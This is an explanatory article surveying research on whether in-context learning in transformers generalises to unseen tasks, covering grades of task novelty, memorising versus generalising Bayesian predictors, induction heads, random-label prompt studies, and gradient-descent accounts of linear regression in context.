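# Does in-context learning generalise to unseen tasks? The competing views and the evidence from inside transformers

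## What in-context learning is, and what counts as a new task

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt to a task from examples in its prompt while the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Most research on it concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Suppose a user types "cheese → fromage, bread → pain, water →" and a language model continues with "eau". The prompt contains no instruction to translate, but two examples were enough for the model to produce the French word.

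The ability became widely known through GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples of a task, and on a few benchmarks it matched or beat models whose weights had been adjusted for that task. They could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks "from scratch" or recognised tasks it had met in training, and they suspected that the answer varied from task to task. A model must learn French in training, for example, but it might well learn how to unscramble words or use an invented word from the examples it is given. Researchers still disagree about how much of in-context learning is recognition and how much is learning new tasks.

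This question is hard to settle with language models, because nobody can list every task in such a large training corpus. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small transformers that researchers train from scratch on tasks they design. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced a setup that later experiments adopted. The experimenter picks a function f at random and builds a prompt from pairs, each containing an input x and its value f(x). The prompt ends with a new input, and the network has to predict its value. Under the paper's definition, a network has learned a class of functions in context if its average error on the final input stays below a chosen bound, for functions drawn from one stated distribution and inputs drawn from another. Success is therefore always relative to a distribution of tasks, and the definition doesn't specify how that distribution relates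 to the training data.

A task parameter is the hidden quantity that defines one task within a family. For a line through the origin, y = wx, it is the slope w. Task diversity is the number of distinct task parameters in the training data.

### Four grades of novelty

Suppose an experimenter draws a hundred slopes at random between 0 and 1 and trains a network on prompts from lines with those slopes. A later prompt can be new in four ways.

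| Grade | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs to a known task | Only the examples in the prompt | One of the hundred training slopes, with values of x that never occurred in training |
| Unseen task | The task parameter, which still comes from the same distribution as the training parameters | A slope of 0.437 that was not among the hundred |
| Out-of-range task | The task parameter, which lies in a region that the training distribution did not cover | A slope of 3 |
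| New family of functions | The form of the rule | A parabola, y = wx² |

The literature has no settled names for these grades, and the phrase "out-of-distribution" causes most of the confusion. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies it to unseen tasks, and its "out-of-distribution" test uses 500 tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) also uses the phrase for any task outside the finite training set. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for out-of-range tasks. Each task in that paper is defined by a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the network trains on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then is tested on directions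 farther away. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the phrase covers new families, such as quadratic functions for a network trained only on linear ones.

Two papers can therefore both describe their tests as "out of distribution", with one reporting success on unseen tasks and the other failure on new task families, without contradicting each other. To interpret either result, the reader needs to know which grade of novelty was tested.

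The grades also don't match difficulty exactly. If training used only the slopes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, then 0.55 is an unseen task and 1.01 is out of range, yet 1.01 is much closer to a training slope. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) accordingly treats the relationship between the new task and the training tasks as part of what an experiment should measure.

### Two ideal predictors

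Researchers compare a network's answers with those of two ideal rules to tell recognition from learning. An example with two coins shows how the rules work.

A model is trained to predict the next coin flip in a sequence. Half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2, and half from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. After training, the model gets a prompt of flips from a new coin, which lands heads with probability 0.6. If the experimenter picked the two training coins at random from all possible biases, the new coin is an unseen task.

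The memorising predictor treats every prompt as coming from one of the training tasks and calculates how probable each task is. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 6 heads and 4 tails the odds are 4² = 16 to 1, so the probability of the 0.8 coin is 16/17, or 0.94. Weighting the two coins' chances of heads by these probabilities gives a forecast of 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 0.76 for heads on the next flip.

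The generalising predictor estimates the task from the prompt alone, treating every task in the family as possible. Under a uniform prior, where all biases between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best forecast of the probability of heads on the next flip is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). After 6 heads in 10 flips, that gives 7/12, or about 0.58.

| Source of the prompt | Flips so far | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
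|---|---|---|---|
| New coin, 0.6 | 6 heads in 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| New coin, 0.6 | 60 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Training coin, 0.8 | 8 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Training coin, 0.8 | 80 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With 60 heads in 100 flips, the odds for the 0.8 coin have risen to 4²⁰, about a trillion to one, yet the memorising predictor's error has grown from 0.16 to 0.20. Its odds depend only on how many more heads than tails the prompt contains. After 51 heads in 100 flips, a result typical of a fair coin, it therefore forecasts 0.76, while the generalising predictor forecasts 0.51.

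The recipe carries over to any family of tasks. In the general form that Wurgaft and colleagues give, both predictors compute

forecast = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(next item | task, prompt)

and differ only in the tasks that enter the sum. For the memorising predictor these are the training tasks. For the generalising predictor they are all the tasks in the distribution from which the training tasks came, so that the sum becomes an integral. Coins become urns with several types of ball in their experiments and six-sided dice in those of Yan and colleagues. For linear regression the same definitions lead to two well-known estimators, whose formulas belong with the view that transformers acquire a method.

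The memorising predictor adapts to its prompt rather than recalling stored answers, and it copes with sequences of flips that never occurred in training, so it too does in-context learning. On the training tasks, it is the better rule. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, note that identifying a known task takes a shorter prompt than estimating one from scratch. The third row of the table shows the same advantage. After 10 flips of the 0.8 coin, the memorising predictor is right to two decimal places, while the generalising predictor is 0.05 too low. However, the memorising predictor needs a stored copy of every training task.

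*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the best possible rule for the training objective treats any new context as one of the training tasks, or as a mixture of several when the evidence is unclear. Generalisation to unseen tasks is therefore puzzling, because a network that infers an unseen task correctly has not reached that optimum. Similarly, Goddard and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian predictor gives no probability to tasks outside its training region, so the best it can do on them is choose the nearest task inside it.

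The generalising predictor covers every coin, but it also has a limit, since it assumes that flips are independent. A device that strictly alternates heads and tails belongs to a new family, and the predictor's forecast for it stays near 0.5 however long the prompt grows.

Good answers on training tasks don't show which of the two rules a network has learned. After 100 flips of the 0.8 coin, the two forecasts differ by less than 0.01, and a trained network only approximates any ideal rule, so an answer near 0.8 is consistent with both. Distinguishing the rules requires a prompt from a coin outside the training set, and even that test becomes weaker as task diversity grows. Suppose training had used nineteen coins, at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Given enough flips of a new coin at 0.62, a memorising predictor would forecast 0.60, the value of one of the training coins, and miss by only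 0.02. At high diversity, then, the two rules can produce nearly identical outputs through different computations, which is one reason to look inside the network.

### Looking inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model but may be single coin flips in a small experiment. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, at its own position in the sequence. This vector changes as it passes through the network's layers, and researchers call it the residual stream. Attention heads and feedforward layers both read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head brings in a weighted blend of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on how well each position's contents match a pattern set by the head, or simply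 on where the position is. Feedforward layers, which many papers call MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Because the parts of the network all pass information to each other through the residual stream, researchers can draw the network as a graph and ask which connections matter for a given behaviour. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. Experiments on in-context learning repeatedly use four tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

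An attention readout records how an attention head distributes its weight across tokens. Gibson and colleagues, for instance, measure how much of the first layer's attention goes to the preceding token. Such readouts take little compute and are easy to read, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether attention patterns are enough to explain a model.

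A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors. If the probe can identify, say, which coin produced the prompt, then the vectors contain that information in what *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) calls a "linearly accessible" form, though the network may not use it.

Ablation removes an internal signal to see what the model can no longer do. The experimenter replaces the signal with zeros or with its average over many prompts. The average is the more cautious choice because zero has no special meaning in the network.

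Patching copies an internal signal from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in a signal from a run on "The Louvre is in" shifts the answer towards "Paris", that signal carries information about the landmark. Patching is more selective than ablation because the two prompts differ only in the landmark.

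Ablation and patching give causal evidence, which readouts and probes do not, but that evidence has limits. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when an experimenter disables one attention head, a backup head sometimes takes over its job, so the disabled head looks less important than it is. They also caution that a patching result holds for the prompts in the experiment and does not automatically extend to others. This second limit matters a good deal for questions about new tasks, because a circuit that researchers find on training tasks may play no part in unseen ones.

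### The induction head

The best-known circuit for in-context learning is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in models of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. In the sequence 7 3 9 4 7, for example, it raises the probability that the next token is 3, because 3 came after the earlier 7.

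Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding 3 also contains the information that 7 came before it. At the final 7, the later head uses this information to attend to the 3 and copy it into the prediction. Because the later head depends on what the earlier head has written, the circuit needs two layers. Among models with only attention heads, it appears in those with two layers but not in those with one.

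An induction head's rule works for any tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where learned statistics about which token usually follows which do not help. An induction head is therefore an example of a network learning a procedure it can apply to content absent from its training data.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The evidence was causal in small models without feedforward layers, where ablating the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence in 2022 was mainly correlational. Unlike the experiments on functions, the paper measured in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improved between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text, which mixes all degrees of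 novelty.

Most of the designed tasks also require more than copying one earlier continuation. If 3 has followed 7 twice and 8 has followed it once, a good prediction has to reflect those counts. That needs a statistical induction head, a version of the circuit that averages over all the matches.

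## The view that a prompt only picks out tasks already learned

When a language model sees two English words translated into French and then continues "water →" with "eau", it is using French it learned in training. The examples only had to show that the user wanted French. Some researchers hold that all in-context learning works this way. In their view, the prompt selects a task the model already knows, and a model given an unfamiliar task uses the closest one it knows. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, call these researchers the "representation camp" and contrast them with an "algorithmic camp", which believes that transformers learn to run learning procedures.

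### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the view a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They started from the fact that ordinary documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model can predict the next word well only if it infers what kind of document the text belongs to.

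Their model of the training data has the same structure. Each document starts from a randomly drawn hidden concept, which serves as the task parameter. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. A prompt joins independent examples from one concept, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". A model that has perfectly fitted the training data completes the prompt using the same weighted average as in the coin example, but over concepts instead of coins.

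After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to exp(n·r). Here r is the log of the ratio of the prompt's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one, divided by n. If r converges to a negative value as n grows, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially.

Prompts don't look like training documents, however. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps can count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues therefore require that, for every wrong concept θ,

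Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up how far θ's predictions diverge from those of the right concept θ* over the k tokens of an example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the abrupt start of each example and from the delimiter between examples. When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer converges on the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, even if the extra tokens all belong to the input. A concept too similar to θ* to meet the condition does limited harm, because it makes similar predictions.

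The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the training family, so it explains how retrieval succeeds but does not cover unseen concepts. Xie and colleagues tested those in an experiment. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts and trained small networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. The two larger networks predicted held-out documents equally well, so a theory based only on how well a model fits its training data cannot explain the gain from 81% to 85%.

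In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one concept, and also when their transitions were random. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts. This last result supports the view directly but weakly, because it came from the 4-layer network with the 50-token vocabulary, which did poorly even on familiar concepts, and because five concepts is a very low task diversity.

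### The argument from the training objective

A second argument concludes that a perfectly trained network should only retrieve tasks it has already learned. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) make this argument for linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Training minimises the average squared error on prompts from the training tasks. For any given prompt, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the answers the possible tasks would give, weighted by each task's probability given the prompt. If training contains finitely many tasks, all other tasks have zero probability. The optimum is therefore the memorising predictor, and a network that generalises instead has a higher training loss.

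The same reasoning applies to other kinds of task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that an optimal model of sequences from any distribution of tasks approximates Bayesian prediction with that distribution as the prior, although it does not explicitly run Bayes' rule.

The argument identifies the optimal predictor, but training can push only weakly towards it. For example, the two training coins have biases 0.2 and 0.8, and a training sequence might contain 80 heads in 100 flips. Compared with a predictor given the coin's bias, the memorising predictor has an extra loss of 1 bit over the whole sequence, because the coin is initially unknown. The generalising predictor has an extra loss of about 3.3 bits. Imperfect training might never eliminate this difference of 2.3 bits, which is spread over 100 predictions.

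Training also includes few prompts that would distinguish the two rules. Only about one training sequence in a million would contain exactly 60 heads, the typical result for an unseen coin with bias 0.6. The objective does determine the best forecast for such a sequence, but a wrong forecast would barely raise the average training loss. When tasks have no noise, examples of an unseen task may be impossible under every training task, and the objective then does not determine a forecast. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) similarly argue in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that the training distribution alone does not determine how a Bayesian predictor should respond to instructions that training never paired with the intended task.

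### Random labels in the prompt

An experiment on real language models seemed to confirm the view. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and used two methods of extracting an answer from each model. For nearly all models, random labels lowered the score by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

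Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the real inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped by showing which texts and labels to expect, while the model relied on its training for the connection between them. Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means capturing how inputs relate to labels in the prompt. They accepted that the models do learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to a format and a set of labels.

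Later work overturned the general claim that labels hardly matter. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) showed that the averages had hidden large differences between datasets. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 percentage points for every additional 1% of wrong labels, and it fell by about 0.8 points on a hate-speech dataset. Labels mattered least on tasks where models barely beat chance even with correct labels, because wrong labels could not lower accuracy much further.

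Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, varied the number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. They also measured the probability the model gave to the correct label, which can fall a long way before the model's top answer changes. By this measure, random labels almost always hurt performance when the model could do the task at all, and the harm grew as the prompt got longer. Kossen and colleagues argue that Min and colleagues missed most of this effect because they scored only final answers, used 16 examples, tested just one model above 20 billion weights and included tasks on which performance may have been near chance.

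Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who had written each one. All but one of the models beat chance, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with more examples. This is strong evidence against the claim that models never learn a mapping from the prompt, but weaker evidence against retrieval in general, since a model may know from training how writing styles differ and need the examples only to link a style to a name.

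### Recognition and learning as separate abilities

If labels matter in some conditions and hardly at all in others, language models may be using prompts in two ways. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the inputs and labels, regardless of how they are paired, and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it uses the pairs to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

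They measured recognition with random labels. To measure learning, they removed task descriptions from the prompt and replaced each label with an arbitrary symbol, so that "positive" might become 1 and "negative" 0, with a new assignment for every prompt. They ran both conditions on 16 classification datasets with three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT.

Recognition appeared even in the smallest models. With eight randomly labelled examples, a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above chance. Recognition hardly improved with larger models or longer prompts, while learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the original labels.

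A defender of retrieval can still argue that the model recognised sentiment, a concept it already had, and only attached new names to it. Pan and colleagues concede that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Their experiment shows that models use the pairs in the prompt, but it can't show that the underlying distinction was new to them.

Later studies have treated the two abilities as parts of the same model. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reviews further tests with regression problems, substitution ciphers and very long prompts, and concludes that language models can interpolate between stored knowledge and what the prompt provides.

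### How one Bayesian predictor can retrieve and learn

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, showed that both kinds of behaviour can come from one optimal predictor. They assumed that training tasks form clusters. Suppose half the training slopes lie around +1 and half around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each cluster, and the values of y carry noise with a standard deviation of 1. The predictor responds to a prompt in two ways: it changes the weight of each cluster, and it moves each cluster's centre w towards the examples, to

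(w + δ Σxᵢyᵢ) / (1 + δ Σxᵢ²)

where δ is the variance within a cluster divided by the variance of the noise, or 0.01 in this case.

When the prompt's slope is 0.5, with inputs of size 1 and no noise, the odds in favour of the positive cluster are about 9,000 to 1 after 10 examples, but the cluster's centre has moved only from 1 to 0.95. At this point the predictor has retrieved a cluster but learned almost nothing about the slope. The centre reaches 0.75 after 100 examples and 0.55 after 1,000. Lin and Lee call the early phase task retrieval and the later one task learning.

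The learning phase depends on the spread within the clusters. If the spread shrinks to zero, δ becomes zero, the centres never move, and only the memorising predictor remains. Learning is possible in this model because the training distribution gives every slope some probability, however small, which a finite list of training tasks does not do.

The theory accounts for a puzzling pattern in GPT-3's results. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.2% without examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip in their synthetic data and attributed it to the unfamiliar format of the prompt. Lin and Lee propose that a few examples can lead the model to retrieve the wrong task, and that more examples correct this error.

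It also predicts that examples with misleading labels will help only up to a point. A few should be enough for the model to retrieve a familiar task, but with more, it should begin to fit the labels themselves. Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with examples of an altered form of addition and scored its answers against both the ordinary and the altered rule.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
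|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Error rate, altered addition | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

With two examples, GPT-4 mostly added normally, and with eight it mostly followed the altered rule. When the same researchers extended the random-label experiment beyond 32 examples with other language models, error rates also rose. The original finding therefore holds for short prompts. The theory covers only linear functions and a perfectly trained predictor, so GPT-4's behaviour resembles its predictions but does not follow from them.

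It is doubtful that language models perform Bayesian inference. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to them. This is called the martingale property. For instance, after 6 heads in 10 flips, the generalising predictor forecasts 7/12. After one more flip its forecast will be 8/13 or 7/13, and the weighted average of these is again 7/12. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) examined this property and, according to *AutoElicit* (2024), found that language models violate it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) also found that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. These results count against a literal reading of Xie and colleagues, but not against a looser version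 of the view, because a model can retrieve known tasks while weighing the evidence badly.

### What the view predicts for an unseen task

Retrieval may also explain success on some tasks that were absent from training. Tong and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference can never select a task with zero probability in training. A model may still carry out such a task if a plan breaks it into familiar steps, such as extracting a field from a record, transforming it and checking the result. Errors accumulate over the steps, and their analysis assumes the plan is given. A language model's success on an apparently new task therefore doesn't refute the view unless the experimenter can rule out that the model combined known tasks.

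That defence is harder to make for coins and slopes, where the view makes definite predictions. On an unseen task, the network should answer like the memorising predictor. As examples accumulate, it should settle on the training task that best fits them, and its error should level off instead of shrinking towards zero. That training task should also be identifiable from the network's internal signals. Raventós and colleagues found networks that behaved like the memorising predictor when task diversity was low.

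On this view, more training on the same tasks should bring the network's predictions closer to the memorising predictor's, because it brings the loss closer to its minimum. Adding training tasks should help only by putting a known task closer to the new one, and this takes many more tasks when each has many dimensions. Halving the typical distance to the nearest training task takes about twice as many tasks if each is a single slope, but about 2⁸ = 256 times as many if each consists of eight numbers. The view is therefore wrong about any network that solves unseen tasks accurately while the nearest training tasks are still far away.

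## The view that transformers acquire a method for solving new tasks

A competing view is that training can give a transformer a general method for working out a task from examples, just as a line-fitting program can fit any line. A transformer with such a method could estimate a slope that was not in its training data, however far that slope was from the ones it was trained on. This view emerged in 2022, when three groups trained transformers on linear regression. Statisticians already know the best methods for this problem, so the groups could compare a transformer's answers with those of each method.

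### The first regression experiments

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* extended the line y = wx to 20 dimensions. The input x becomes a list of 20 numbers, and w, which defines the task, becomes a list of 20 weights. The output is w·x, the sum of each number times its weight. Every prompt used a new w drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and contained no added noise. A 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters trained on 32 million of these prompts.

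Without noise, 20 examples determine all 20 weights, so least squares, the standard method, makes no error. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error on new tasks was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 examples, many weight vectors can fit the data, and least squares picks the smallest. The transformer still performed about as well as least squares in this case.

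The network was too accurate to have simply stored the training vectors and looked up the closest one. By the paper's calculation, even the best of the 32 million vectors would typically leave an error of about 0.2, some 300 times the network's. In another run, the training prompts used only 10,000 different vectors. The best of those would leave an error of about 0.5, yet the network did nearly as well as before.

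The same approach worked for other families, including small decision trees. After 100 examples of a new tree, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. The transformer had an advantage because it had trained on trees of exactly this kind. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, the only feature these trees use.

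These results suggest that the network had some method but do not identify it. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with several textbook methods on 8-dimensional regression. Without noise, a 16-layer network's predictions were very close to those of least squares and much further from those of nearest-neighbour methods. With noise, the best method is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate towards zero. How far it should pull depends on how noisy the data are and how widely the task parameters vary. For every combination of noise and parameter variation tested, ridge regression with the correct amount of pull matched the network best.

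A one-layer network came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers resembled ridge regression even on noiseless data, and those with eight or more resembled least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside a network trained on 4-dimensional tasks. Their probes recovered the sum of each output times its input, Σyᵢxᵢ, from about layer 7, and the least-squares estimate of w from about layer 12, the same order as in a calculation by hand. However, the probes had to be nonlinear to work well, and probes cannot show whether the network uses the values they recover.

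### How one attention layer can take a step of gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, starts from a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a few transformer layers can carry out one step of gradient descent on an example in the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler construction that needs only one attention layer.

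For N examples, the error of a guess w is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input is therefore

w₁·x_new = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_new)

Each example contributes its output yᵢ, weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Attention computes sums of this form. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position, and adds up value vectors in proportion to the matches. Standard attention first applies the softmax function, which turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1. The construction uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, so each weight is the product of key and query.

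Suppose each example occupies one token, which holds xᵢ and yᵢ, and the last token holds x_new and a zero. The layer's weights can make xᵢ the key, x_new the query and yᵢ the value, and multiply the sum by η/N. The output is (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_new), which is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

For instance, the examples (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) lie on a line of slope 0.5. With η = 0.2, the first step gives w₁ = 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2) = 0.25, half the true slope. A step size of 0.4 would have reached the true slope in one step, but the layer's weights fix η before the prompt is given, and no single value suits every prompt.

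Further layers bring the estimate closer. In the full construction, the layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new w's prediction from each yᵢ. The outputs 0.5 and 1 become 0.25 and 0.5, which are the errors that remain with w₁. A second, identical layer uses these errors to add 0.1 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.125, which brings the slope to 0.375. A network with K such layers takes K steps.

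### Whether trained networks use this construction

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on 10-dimensional tasks with 10 examples each. Its error equalled that of one gradient step with the best fixed step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent failed in the same way, because the step size no longer suited the data. Together, these results are much better evidence that the layer learned gradient descent than similar predictions alone would be.

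The match was weaker in more realistic networks. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it that also transforms the inputs at each step. The predictions of five-layer networks still agreed closely with those of this version, but averaging the weights now raised the error. Softmax attention reduced the agreement further. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

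Even the clean result for one layer does little to settle whether transformers retrieve training tasks or learn a method for solving new ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later proof that the best solution for a simplified linear transformer is a single gradient step, with step sizes adapted to the data's different directions. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* points out that linear attention also cannot express the memorising predictor, so these networks could not have retrieved training tasks that way, whatever their training data.

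Full transformers may use methods other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence for gradient descent "still unclear" and constructs a transformer that calculates the least-squares answer directly. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives an example of a network that uses a direct solution of this kind after training with a penalty that favours small weights. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) mentions work from 2024 in which prompts altered to mislead one transformer often failed to mislead a classical algorithm, or even a second transformer trained from a different random start. Networks with similar average errors may therefore calculate their answers differently. Maleki, Sen and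 colleagues (2026), in a survey of statistical theory in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe the idea that each layer performs one gradient step as "still-debated".

The view that transformers acquire a method does not depend on this dispute, since least squares would solve unseen tasks however the transformer computed it. Testing the view requires an experiment in which retrieval and a method give different answers, and most early studies did not include one. They drew a new w for every prompt, so the training distribution covered every possible w. An ideal Bayesian predictor for that distribution gives the same answers as least squares or ridge regression, so a transformer's success in these studies is equally compatible with the theory of Xie and colleagues.

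### Two predictors for a limited set of tasks

Raventós and colleagues separated the two by limiting the number of training tasks. They drew M vectors w from an 8-dimensional Gaussian in which each weight has mean 0 and variance 1. Every training prompt used one of these vectors, with new inputs and noise of variance σ² = 0.25 in the outputs. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, and the network predicted each output from the examples before it. They tested the network on both the training vectors and new ones from the same Gaussian.

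The memorising predictor for this problem is called dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It estimates w as a weighted average of the training vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The weight pᵢ is the probability of training task i given the prompt, and it falls rapidly as the task's errors on the examples grow.

The generalising predictor is ridge regression:

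ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds one example's input per row, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. In one dimension the formula reduces to

ŵ = Σxⱼyⱼ / (Σxⱼ² + σ²)

The formula for the estimate follows from Bayes' rule. Under the Gaussian prior, the probability of a slope w given the examples is proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wxⱼ)²/2σ² − w²/2). This is again a bell curve, and setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives its centre. The σ² in the denominator comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

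Suppose the only training slopes are +1 and −1, the true slope is 0.5, every input has size 1 and the outputs happen to fall exactly on the line. Each example has a squared error of 0.25 under slope +1 and 2.25 under slope −1. Dividing the difference of 2 by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 4, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by e⁴, or about 55. After n examples, dMMSE therefore estimates the slope as (e⁴ⁿ − 1)/(e⁴ⁿ + 1), while ridge regression estimates it as 0.5n/(n + 0.25).

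| Examples | dMMSE | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

After two examples, the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the wrong slope, and further examples will not correct it. If the true slope were 1, its estimate after one example would be 0.999, closer than ridge regression's 0.80.

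### What the networks did as the number of tasks grew

The base model had 8 layers and was trained on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 training tasks, its error closely tracked that of dMMSE. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved less like dMMSE and more like ridge regression, doing much better than dMMSE on new tasks and somewhat worse on the training tasks. At 32,768 tasks, it performed about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while dMMSE was still clearly worse.

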